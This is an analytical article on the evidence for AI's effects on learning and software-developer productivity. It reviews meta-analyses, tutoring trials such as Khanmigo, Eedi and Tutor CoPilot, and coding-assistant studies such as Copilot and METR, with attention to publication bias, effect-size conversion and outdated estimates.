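|---|---|---|
| 51 studies of ChatGPT | 0.867 (retracted) | 0.37 |
| 1,840 effects of AI on learning | about 0.6 | 0.196 |
| 37 studies of AI and mathematics | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Much of the gap between 0.196 and 0.50 probably comes from the choice of studies. Bartoš and colleagues included results from 67 meta-analyses, some of which covered older forms of AI. The Freiburg team included only studies of generative AI that measured mathematics performance and had a control group without generative AI. The true effect can be larger in a narrower set of studies, and careful screening can remove bad studies that would distort the average.

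But the choice of subject can matter even among studies of generative AI. In *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education*, Boolzen, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) pooled studies across science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Only four of the studies concerned mathematics. *LLAMA LIMA* reports their corrected effect for the pooled studies as 0.076 SD.

The Freiburg team leaves out theses, dissertations and unpublished reports, so it may miss disappointing results. With only 37 studies and such varied effects, its tests could easily fail to detect moderate publication bias. The lack of a clear sign of bias is therefore less reassuring than it would be with several hundred similar trials.

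Analysts must also decide how to handle studies that report several results. Suppose one study reports ten outcomes, each with an effect of 1.0 SD, and nine other studies report one outcome each, with an effect of 0.2 SD. Treating all 19 results as separate studies gives an average of 0.62 SD, while averaging within each study first gives 0.28 SD. The Freiburg team used a model that groups results by study. The average stayed between 0.516 and 0.536 SD when the team changed the model's assumptions about how closely those results are related. This choice therefore explains little of the high mathematics estimate, though it could matter more in other meta-analyses.

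The remaining choice is how to model publication bias. In most models, a correlation between large effects and large standard errors counts as a sign of missing studies, but measuring effects in SD units produces some of that correlation automatically. With two groups of 30 pupils, the standard error is about 0.26 when the estimated effect is zero and 0.32 when it is 2 SD, even if researchers publish everything. The distortion is small for modest effects, but some effects in this literature are very large.

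Researchers can deal with this by checking whether methods with different assumptions agree. Luskova and colleagues did so for pandemic learning loss, and their two preferred methods, RoBMA and an instrumental-variable method called MAIVE, both gave an effect of about −0.12 SD. Such agreement is better evidence than a single corrected average, and the same check would be useful for AI and learning.

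The corrected estimates differ, but their credible intervals (0.000 to 0.323 and 0.00 to 0.72) overlap, and a true average of 0.25 SD would fit both. There is some reason to expect more than 0.196 SD from a mathematics tool that supports a teacher, but not from AI in education in general.

### What pooling cannot repair

Pooling studies reduces random error but not bias that the studies share. Suppose an AI tutor adds 0.10 SD, and in every study the AI group also gets extra practice worth 0.30 SD. Combining a hundred such studies would give a precise estimate of 0.40 SD, four times the tutor's own effect. Corrections for publication bias would not help, because the extra practice inflates the estimates from large and small studies equally and so creates no asymmetry in the funnel plot.

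Errors of this kind are plausible here, since Lawson and colleagues could confirm fully matched teaching, practice and time in only about a tenth of the comparisons they audited. In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich and colleagues (2025) checked whether some of the experiments in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis described exactly how pupils used ChatGPT, explained what the control group did, and used a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority met all three of these basic conditions. The commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* also calls the choice of outcome measures a major weakness of the field.

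Shared errors can also make an average too low. If 40% of the control group use ChatGPT at home and benefit as much as the AI group, a trial will measure only 60% of the true effect. Studies of outdated models will also understate what current ones can do. The corrected average of 0.196 SD is therefore not an upper limit on the benefit of a good tutor.

Early meta-analyses were especially likely to contain weak studies. Tuomi told 404 Media that a decent study usually takes many months to set up and another year or more to publish. Wang and Fan's paper came out only two and a half years after ChatGPT, so it had to rely heavily on research that was quick to run and publish. Adding better trials will improve the average only slowly if reviewers keep all the old ones.

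Pooling trials also cannot show effects on outcomes that the trials did not measure. None of the 66 trials in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* followed students into practice to see whether they worked differently or their patients did better.

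## AI tutors from short lessons to full school years

A pooled average can combine trials that lasted an hour with trials that lasted a school year. AI tutors had an effect of around 1 SD after single lessons at Harvard, but less than 0.1 SD per school year in Tennessee. The trials also differ in who took part, what the control group did and who started the conversations with the AI, so the gap does not show that AI tutors stop working after a few weeks.

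### Trials lasting from one lesson to eight months

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard tested a ChatGPT-based tutor on 194 students in an introductory physics course. According to The Hechinger Report, some students learned a topic in class while the rest learned it from the tutor in their dormitories, and the groups swapped for a second topic the following week. Students took a short test at the start and end of each lesson. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and Kestin and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.73 to 1.3 SD.

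The control class was a strong comparison because students solved problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. But the conditions also suited the tutor. Kestin's team gave it the correct solutions and detailed teaching instructions, and supervised the sessions over Zoom, so students could not ignore the tutor. The benefit does not seem limited to one physics course, since *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a gain.

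*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank after-school programme in nine secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, pupils worked on English in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, in two 90-minute sessions a week. Teachers provided the opening prompt and kept pupils on task, so the conversation didn't depend on a pupil deciding to ask for help. The overall effect was 0.31 SD on a test of English, AI and digital skills. It was 0.24 SD on the English questions alone and 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year.

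Pupils in the control group had no after-school sessions, so the estimate includes the benefit of up to 18 extra hours of supervised study. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers explains the result, because human tutoring does little in large groups. They suggest that a future trial include a group with human tutors and no technology.

Only 64% of pupils assigned to the programme took the final test, compared with 50% of the control group. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect remains positive and significant after they allow for this difference. However, equalising the two rates would mean removing about 22% of the programme's test-takers. In the worst case, where those were its highest scorers, the group's average would fall by almost 0.4 SD, which is more than the whole effect. That is unlikely, and other problems lowered the measured effect, as power cuts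 disrupted the sessions and some control pupils attended them. The headline estimate also falls by half, to 0.16 SD, when the largest school is excluded.

Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in eleven schools in Ghana. Pupils had a phone for about an hour a week over eight months. According to Oreopoulos and Low, they gained about 0.36 SD more than pupils without access. The trial lasted nearly a school year, so long trials do not always produce small effects.

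In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave the AI to human tutors instead of pupils. The 783 tutors taught mathematics by online chat to 1,013 pupils in a district in the southern United States. For about seven weeks, a randomly chosen half of the tutors could click a button for suggested replies. These tutors' pupils passed the end-of-lesson quiz 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other tutors' pupils. The gain was 9 percentage points among pupils of the lower-rated tutors.

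Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 gives an approximate effect in SD, which here is about 0.10 on the quizzes. However, Wang and colleagues had registered a year-end mathematics test as their main outcome. They switched to the quizzes because pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool more than expected. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise year-end test scores by 0.024 SD, about a quarter of the effect on the quizzes.

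*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Eedi is a mathematics platform that offers help when a pupil gets the first question in a unit wrong. Some pupils received a pre-written hint. The others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors checked all of LearnLM's messages and approved 76% with little or no change.

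Pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors has a 95% interval of −1.4 to 12.4 points, so it may have been no better than the human tutors, but it was almost certainly better than the hints.

### Khanmigo over two school years

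Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee trial is much larger and longer. In each of the 18 schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual lessons, which also included learning software in 14 of the schools. Four of those schools used only software in these lessons, and ten combined it with other teaching.

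| | Effect on all assigned pupils (SD per school year) | Standard error | Effect of a full year of participation (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 2025–26 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.14 |
| Both years | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.09 |

The estimated effect was larger in the second year, when pupils also practised for longer, but chance could easily account for the difference between the years (p = 0.61). The combined estimate has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.13 SD, so it is not quite statistically significant. An analysis by term, which Oreopoulos and Low registered in advance, found a significant gain of 0.040 SD per term.

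The researchers also registered the state's annual mathematics test as a main outcome and will add those results once they are final. The state test will be a useful check because the current estimates come from a different test, and Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on that test to choose their exercises, so their practice may have matched it unusually closely.

Each hour of practice in Tennessee raised scores by about 0.007 SD, similar to the gain per hour from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. An earlier non-randomized study of the platform found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently.

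Pupils had little contact with the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils in the second year to records of their exercises. Almost all (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Bare answers to the tutor's questions made up 39% of all messages, and clicks on suggested prompts made up 24%. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

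### Why the effect fell from about 1 SD to under 0.1

| Trial | Who started the conversation | Control group | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Scheduled lesson | Active class | Test at end of lesson | 0.73 to 1.3 |
| Eedi and Google | Platform, after a mistake | Written hints | First question of next unit | about 0.23 |
| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutor | Tutors without AI | Quiz at end of lesson | about 0.10 |
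| Nigeria | Teacher, with a set prompt | No extra sessions | English test after six weeks | 0.24 |
| Rori in Ghana | Scheduled phone session | No access | Mathematics test | 0.36 |
| Khanmigo, second year | Mostly the pupil | Usual remedial lessons | Standardized mathematics test | 0.08 |

The choice of outcome test alone can account for a difference this large. In the Eedi trial, pupils first retried the question they had got wrong. They succeeded 93.0% of the time after a chat with LearnLM and 65.4% after a hint, an effect of about 1.1 SD. On the first question of the next unit, the effect was 0.23 SD, almost four fifths smaller, with the same pupils, tutor and control group. The drop may be different for the Harvard study, where the test covered a whole lesson, but a tutor with an effect of 1 SD straight after a lesson could still have a much smaller effect on a broad test months later.

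The Eedi trial also shows how much the comparison group matters. LearnLM's effect on the next unit was 0.23 SD compared with hints and about 0.13 SD compared with human tutors. Different comparison groups may explain part of the gap between the Nigerian and Tennessee results, because Nigerian pupils with Copilot got extra sessions, whereas Tennessee pupils with Khanmigo gave up other remedial teaching to use it. The two trials cannot show how much of the gap this explains, since neither included the other's kind of control group.

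Total study time explains little of the difference in effect sizes. The largest effect came from the shortest exposure, a single lesson with the tutor at Harvard. Pupils in Tennessee averaged 10.8 hours on Khan Academy in the second year, and attendance of 72% in Nigeria implies about 13 hours. Time spent in conversation with the AI may explain more, because it filled the Harvard and Nigerian sessions but only a small part of the Tennessee ones.

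Chance cannot explain the gap between Harvard and Tennessee. Even if the Harvard trial had compared two separate groups of 97 students, the standard error would have been about 0.15 SD, so its lower estimate of 0.73 SD is nearly five standard errors from zero. The significance filter barely exaggerates results that strong. In Tennessee, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the second year is about 0.16 SD. Chance could, however, explain the gap between Nigeria and Tennessee. The effect on English in Nigeria (0.24 SD) and the effect of a full year of participation in Tennessee (0.14 SD) differ by only about one standard error, so the two programmes may have worked equally well.

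The learners also differed. Harvard undergraduates are used to studying alone, while the Tennessee sessions were for pupils who had fallen behind. In Nigeria, pupils with better earlier marks gained more from Copilot. None of these trials gave the same tutor to both kinds of learner, so nobody can say how much of the fall in effect sizes is due to the difference in learners.

### Did the later trials measure non-use or a weak tutor?

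Defenders of AI tutors can argue that the Tennessee result is weak evidence about the tutor, because pupils hardly used it. Suppose Khanmigo would add 0.3 SD a year, about the average effect of human tutoring, if pupils consulted it after every mistake. If the benefit is proportional to use, consulting it 17% of the time would add only 0.05 SD. The standard error in the second year was 0.041 SD, and the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without the tutor, so it could not distinguish a tutor as effective as a human one from a tutor that adds nothing.

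The elementary reading trials are even less informative about the AI. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI reading tutor to all 355 pupils in two school districts. They randomly assigned some pupils to work with a person who encouraged them to use it, so the trials estimate the effect of that person, not of the AI. Pupils working alone averaged 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other, compared with the 30 minutes the provider recommends, and nearly half never used the tutor.

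Human support added about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, and reading scores did not improve. The lead researcher, Carly Robinson, told Chalkbeat in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that pupils never used the tutor nearly enough to show whether it works. VoxDev's *Using edtech in the classroom* reports that teachers also often under-use older learning software, or use it unevenly, when nobody oversees them directly.

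A fairer test of the tutor needs software that starts the conversation and a control group that uses the same software without the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment that had both, with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Pupils used a mathematics platform called NUMI for one class period. After a wrong answer, the AI version guided them through the problem, while the ordinary version showed a worked solution. Half of the pupils in each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

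Among pupils with the three-in-a-row rule, the AI raised the chance that the next answer after a mistake was correct by 8.5 percentage points, but pupils using it took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of those who had practised with the AI correctly answered a question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it, a difference of about 0.07 SD (p = 0.065). Without the rule, the AI made almost no difference to what pupils remembered.

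The 0.07 SD is among the most favourable of several comparisons, so it may be somewhat too high. It is still not negligible for a single lesson, because practice itself raised scores on the same exercise by only about 4 points. Tests taken during practice can also mislead. Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who got three answers in a row right by 29 points, but a week later those pupils did no better than the others.

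The defence is therefore partly right, because low use prevents the two-year trial from measuring how well Khanmigo teaches. But the companion experiment gives little reason to think that more use would restore an effect of 1 SD. Even when the software started the help, the gain a week later was modest. The experiment covered only one class period, so it cannot show whether such gains would add up over a year of regular use or fade between lessons.

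The tutor itself may also be part of the reason for low use. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils sent messages, so having to click to open it was evidently not the main obstacle. In the Eedi trial, 44% of the human tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages adjusted the pace, often because pupils had lost patience with its questions. Khanmigo also answers questions with questions, and pupils may avoid it for the same reason.

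Eedi's second trial could settle more of this. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the trial assigns 1,525 pupils in ten schools to ordinary exercises and videos, a human tutor, or one of two versions of an AI tutor. The AI tutor starts a conversation whenever a pupil gets a diagnostic question wrong. The outcome is the pupils' score on a standardized mathematics test after 12 weeks. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026.

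Human tutors check every AI message in this trial, so it does not test an AI tutor working alone. If Eedi assigned pupils individually, with about 380 in each group and earlier marks explaining 60% of the variation in scores, the standard error would be around 0.05 SD. The trial would then have 80% power only for effects of about 0.13 SD or more, so it could easily miss an effect as small as Khanmigo's.

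### Human tutoring at scale

Estimates for human tutors have fallen in much the same way. In 1984, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor scored 2 SD higher than pupils in ordinary classes. Later randomized trials average about 0.3 SD. Kraft, Schueler and Falken pooled 265 randomized trials and found that effects dropped sharply as programmes grew. In the trials most like a large American programme with a standardized test, the average effect was a third to a half as large as in the full set.

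If an AI tutor has a smaller effect in a large trial than in a small one, that is weak evidence that AI tutors are worse than human ones. Large human programmes struggle to find staff, schedule sessions and keep to the original method. Pupils can, however, ignore a chat window more easily than a person. The fair comparison for Khanmigo is a large human programme, not Bloom's figure or the best small trial.

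Intensive human tutoring still produces larger gains than Khanmigo did. Oreopoulos and Low put the annual effect of human tutoring at 0.2 to 0.4 SD, compared with 0.14 SD for a full year of participation in the second year of their study. But human tutoring costs several thousand dollars per pupil, while the Khan Academy licence costs about $15, so the package looks like very good value however much the AI contributes to the gains.

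AI may also help human tutoring programmes grow. An expanding programme often has to hire less experienced tutors, and Tutor CoPilot helped the pupils of the weakest tutors most. It cost about $20 per tutor per year. If that result holds on a year-end test, Tutor CoPilot would address one cause of the decline.

### Why "years of learning" mislead

De Simone and colleagues describe the gain from a six-week programme in Nigeria as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. They convert effect sizes into school years, as Google and Fab AI did in Sierra Leone, and count a year as about 0.16 SD. The English effect of 0.24 SD therefore becomes 1.5 years, and the overall effect of 0.31 SD becomes 2.

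The number of years of learning an effect represents depends heavily on the benchmark. Figures from Luskova and colleagues on pandemic learning loss imply about 0.4 SD per year. On that scale, the English effect in Nigeria equals only 0.6 years. Henkel and colleagues described Rori's 0.36 SD effect as roughly one extra year of learning, although it was larger than the effect in Nigeria that was converted to two years.

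The conversion also treats different kinds of learning as equivalent. The two-year figure is based partly on questions about AI, which an ordinary year of English lessons would not cover. The 1.5-year figure comes from a test aligned with the curriculum for the programme period, so pupils who gain 0.24 SD on it have not learned the next year and a half of the English syllabus.

The "1.5 years" figure also leaves out how uncertain the gain is and how long it lasts. The 95% interval for the English effect runs from about 0.10 to 0.37 SD, or roughly 0.7 to 2.4 years by the same conversion. De Simone and colleagues also calculate the gain in years of high-quality schooling, which adjusts for how much pupils learn in Nigerian schools. That gain is 0.3 years if the benefit lasts one year and 0.9 if it lasts until the pupils finish school. The trial tested pupils only at the end of the programme,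 so it can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

The conversion gives an absurd result when applied to a forecast. De Simone and colleagues found that each extra day of attendance added about 0.03 SD and that the relationship looked linear over the 12 sessions. They extended this trend to a full school year of 72 sessions and predicted a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. By their own conversion, the upper figure equals about 14 years of schooling in one year. Rori's pupils gained 0.36 SD in eight months, so the gain from each extra day almost certainly shrinks well before the end of the year.

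## Coding assistants: shrinking estimates and improving tools

Estimates of how much coding assistants help shrank as researchers moved from set exercises to ordinary work, much as estimates for AI tutors shrank as trials grew longer. The tools also improved over the same period. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot suggested the next few lines of code, whereas a current agent can write a finished program from a description of the task. An old estimate may therefore exaggerate the benefit of the tool in the trial and still be too low for current tools.

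### Trials from 2022 to 2024

Peng and colleagues ran their Copilot experiment in May and June 2022. They calculated the 55.8% saving in time using only the programmers who finished the assigned task, 35 in each group. Four of these programmers, all in the group without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result holds when they are excluded.

The interval of 21% to 89% implies a standard error of about 17 points, so a saving had to exceed 34% to count as significant. If the true saving were 21%, significant results from this design would average about 44%, an exaggeration ratio of 2.1. The actual estimate is even higher, which would take unusually good luck, and an easy task is probably part of the reason.

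Cui and colleagues analysed three experiments in which companies gave Copilot to a random part of their staff. They counted pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) and estimated the effect on developers who adopted the tool.

| Company | Experiment | Developers | Increase in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | 27% | 13 points |
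| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | 18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | 54% | 43 points |

The precision-weighted average is a 26% increase, the figure later papers usually quote, with an interval of about 6% to 46%. Only the Microsoft result is significant on its own. The estimates are noisy despite the thousands of developers because the groups' use of Copilot differed only for short periods. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but in April the company gave everyone access. If the true gain were 15%, significant results from a design this noisy would average about 27%, close to the published 26%.

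Cui and colleagues also report a much smaller gain of 6%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, from a comparison that does not rely only on random assignment. This estimate is more precise but less trustworthy, because the output of developers who chose to adopt Copilot may have been changing for other reasons.

*Vibe Coding* describes the company experiments as roughly halving the original Copilot figure, but the two numbers are in different units. In tasks per hour, the original gain was 126%, about five times the 26% increase in the company experiments. The review also mentions a McKinsey laboratory study of more than 40 of the firm's own developers, which found time savings of the same order as the Copilot trial.

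*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google with a set task designed to be more realistic. The researchers asked 96 Google engineers to add a logging service to ten existing files, using the company's own systems, and gave a random half of them three AI features. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114, a saving of 16%. Adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers raised the estimated saving to 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

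The simple comparison of the two groups is significant (p = 0.038), but the adjusted one is not (p = 0.086). Every version of the adjusted analysis still gave a saving of between 21% and 26%, but the trial was too small to measure such an effect well. If the true saving is 21%, a trial with this precision would reach significance only about 40% of the time.

Taking 21% less time means finishing about 27% more tasks per hour, so Google's result is very close to the 26% from the three companies. The match is limited evidence because both intervals are wide, and Google measured time on a single exercise while the three companies measured weekly output. Still, a gain of around a quarter was a reasonable estimate for professional developers using the tools of 2022 to 2024.

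### The slowdown in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, criticised both types of earlier trial. A toy web server probably resembles code the models saw in training, which gives AI an unfair advantage. If developers with AI split the same work into smaller pull requests, the number of pull requests can rise without any gain in productivity.

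Their own trial, for METR, avoided both problems. Sixteen developers first listed real tasks from open-source projects, and the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each between February and June 2025. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

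Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using interviews and 143 hours of labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the likely causes were specific to experts working on large, familiar projects with high standards, so Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers or to later models.

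People who doubt large AI benefits should discount this result the way they would discount a large gain. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero. If AI really made these tasks take 5% longer, repeats of this trial that found a statistically significant slowdown would show an average slowdown of about 21%. A reanalysis on the web forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, also allowed for differences between trials. If those differences are as large as in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. The reanalysis put the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79%.

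### Perceived and measured speed

Developers in METR's trial predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. A developer who thinks a task took 80% of its normal time when it took 119% has overestimated their speed by about half. Outside experts predicted even larger savings than the developers did, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

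Participants in the Copilot trial, by contrast, underestimated the benefit. Peng and colleagues asked them how much the tool had raised their productivity, and their average estimate was 35%. The measured increase in tasks per hour was 126%. Programmers can therefore badly misjudge the benefit in either direction, so no standard discount will correct their estimates.

Newer surveys are hard to use because workers may overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. If the workers were as overoptimistic as the developers in the early-2025 trial, the true range would be about 0.9 to 1.3, so even the direction of the effect would be uncertain. This correction is only illustrative, because value is different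 from speed and workers in 2026 have had more practice with the tools.

### Pooled estimates by setting

Maier and colleagues combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programming productivity, including all four trials above. They registered their plan in December 2025 and covered research published up to that month.

| Setting | Estimates | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
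| Companies | 4 | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 |
| All | 16 | 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58) |

Only the laboratory average and the overall average differ significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues conclude that controlled experiments may overstate what organisations can expect in everyday development. The individual trials also suggest this, but the difference between laboratories and companies is smaller than it appears in the table.

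One reason is that the effects are measured in standard deviations, so their size depends on how much the outcome varies. Developers at Microsoft averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, so a 26% increase is 0.15 SD. Google's trial found nearly the same gain in speed, but that gain is about 0.35 SD because engineers' times on a single exercise varied less than weekly output does. An effect of 0.19 SD, which an employer might dismiss as negligible, could therefore mean a quarter more work.

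Four of the five estimates behind the open-source average of 0.01 come from studies that compared projects without random assignment and counted commits, which are small saved changes to code. Only METR's early-2025 trial was randomized. The average is therefore weak evidence that AI does nothing for open-source developers, particularly since five estimates are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

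Smaller studies found larger effects, and the pattern was too strong to attribute to chance (Egger's test, z = 4.52). Trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing, added none. Maier and colleagues suggest that real differences between settings could explain the pattern, but neither method can rule out missing studies.

Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 SD, compared with 0.50 for the rest, although the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.089). Maier and colleagues rated all seven laboratory estimates as having a high risk of bias, so every lower-risk estimate comes from a company or an open-source project. The higher-risk studies could have found larger effects because of flawed methods, easier tasks or both, and 16 estimates are too few to separate these explanations.

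True effects also varied between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. This implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.6 to 1.3 SD for a new setting, so the average of 0.33 is a poor guide to the effect on any particular team.

### METR's second experiment

In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with the same basic design. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, submitting more than 800 tasks in total. Many of the developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs with little supervision. The table compares the results with the earlier ones. Figures from the company experiments are converted to time per task, which assumes that working hours and task size stayed the same.

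| Trial | Tools | Change in time per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | −21% | −32% to −6% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, returning developers | Latest tools, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
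| METR, new developers | Latest tools, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. Comparing the two experiments directly, however, suggests that the effect changed. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 in the second, a drop of about 31%. A rough interval for that drop is 5% to 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because six of the original 16 developers did not return, and they may have benefited less or more than the others.

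METR believes that the late-2025 figures understate the gain from AI, mainly because some developers refused to take part and others held back tasks they wanted to use AI for. One participant described holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had one task like that and nine ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI saves 6%, AI would cut the total time from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of half. If the developer submitted only the nine ordinary tasks, the measured saving would be 6%.

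Working with several agents at once also made it hard for developers to say how long each task took. For example, a task might take 45 minutes without AI. With an agent, the developer might spend ten minutes giving instructions, work on something else for 40 minutes, and then check the result for ten. Recording the full hour would make the task look 33% slower with AI, although it took only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, 56% less than without AI. METR treats the affected times as unreliable and considers this a less serious problem than the missing developers and tasks.

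The results may not be a lower bound. Developers in the first trial were wrong about how much AI helped them, so a refusal to work without it may reflect enjoyment or habit rather than a large time saving. One developer hesitated to return simply because they liked using AI so much. METR's explanation requires the missing developers and tasks to have above-average gains, which nobody has measured.

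A reanalysis of METR's data gives some support to that explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. Developers may therefore be able to predict to some extent which tasks benefit most, even if they overestimate the savings.

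TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains resembled the highest in the data. This raised the saving to 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others and deliberately favoured high values, so the figure illustrates how much selection could matter. It isn't an upper limit, because the missing tasks could have larger gains than any in the data.

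### Separating an inflated estimate from an outdated one

An inflated estimate was too large even for the tool and people in the trial, while an outdated one may have been accurate at the time but no longer describes the effect of the tools programmers use. Nobody has much reason to repeat the 2022 trial with the 2022 version of Copilot, so readers have to correct the old estimate themselves before they ask what has changed.

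For the Copilot trial, a sensible prior might be centred on a 21% saving, in line with the company and Google results, with a spread of 15 points because the task was easier. The shrinkage formula then gives the trial 43% of the weight and lowers the estimate from 55.8% to about 36%. The 2022 tool therefore probably made programmers about 1.6 times as fast on that kind of exercise, rather than the 2.3 times implied by the original estimate.

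The order matters because any error in the starting figure carries through to the final one. Suppose later evidence showed that a newer model made programmers 1.5 times as fast as the 2022 tool did on the same exercise. The total speedup would be 3.4 starting from the raw estimate, but 2.3 starting from the corrected one. Skipping the second step is just as bad, because a reader would apply the corrected figure of 1.6 to a tool that does considerably more.

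The slowdown measured in early 2025 should be shrunk in the same way. If the prior is again centred on a 21% saving, with a spread of about 20%, the estimate shrinks from tasks taking 19% longer to about 13% longer. With a spread of 10%, it shrinks to about 2% longer. Either way, the corrected figure describes expert developers using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone who quotes the 19% as evidence against the agents of late 2026 is relying on an estimate that may have been too large and on tools that few developers still use.

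The model, the software around it, the users' experience, and the tasks they choose may all have changed since an old trial. Evidence about one of these is most useful when the others stayed the same. METR's returning developers are useful here because the people and the basic method stayed the same while the tools improved. But those developers had also gained several months of practice, so the 31% fall combines the effects of better tools and more practice.

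The decline in the estimated effect from the Copilot trial to the early-2025 trial is almost no evidence of whether the tools improved. In the Copilot trial, freelancers wrote a toy program, while in the early-2025 trial, experts worked on million-line projects. The estimate could have fallen even if models had improved greatly in between.

### Flat trial results and rising capability

Maier and colleagues also tracked how the pooled effect changed as they added studies in order of publication. It settled at about 0.33 SD and did not rise as models improved. They suggest that raw model capability may not be the main driver of productivity.

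The flat line is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each point is an average of all the studies so far, so new results move it slowly. If 12 older estimates averaged 0.3 SD and four new ones averaged 0.6, the overall average would rise only to about 0.38. Half of the 16 estimates come from tools that used GPT-3 or its coding version, Codex, and only one comes from a study that names a Claude model. Later studies also used real projects more often, where effects are smaller, which could have hidden any gain from better models.

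Tests of the models themselves show rapid improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. The update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

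Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Only part of a developer's job is work that requires little judgement, so a large rise in the time horizon need not produce an equal rise in output.

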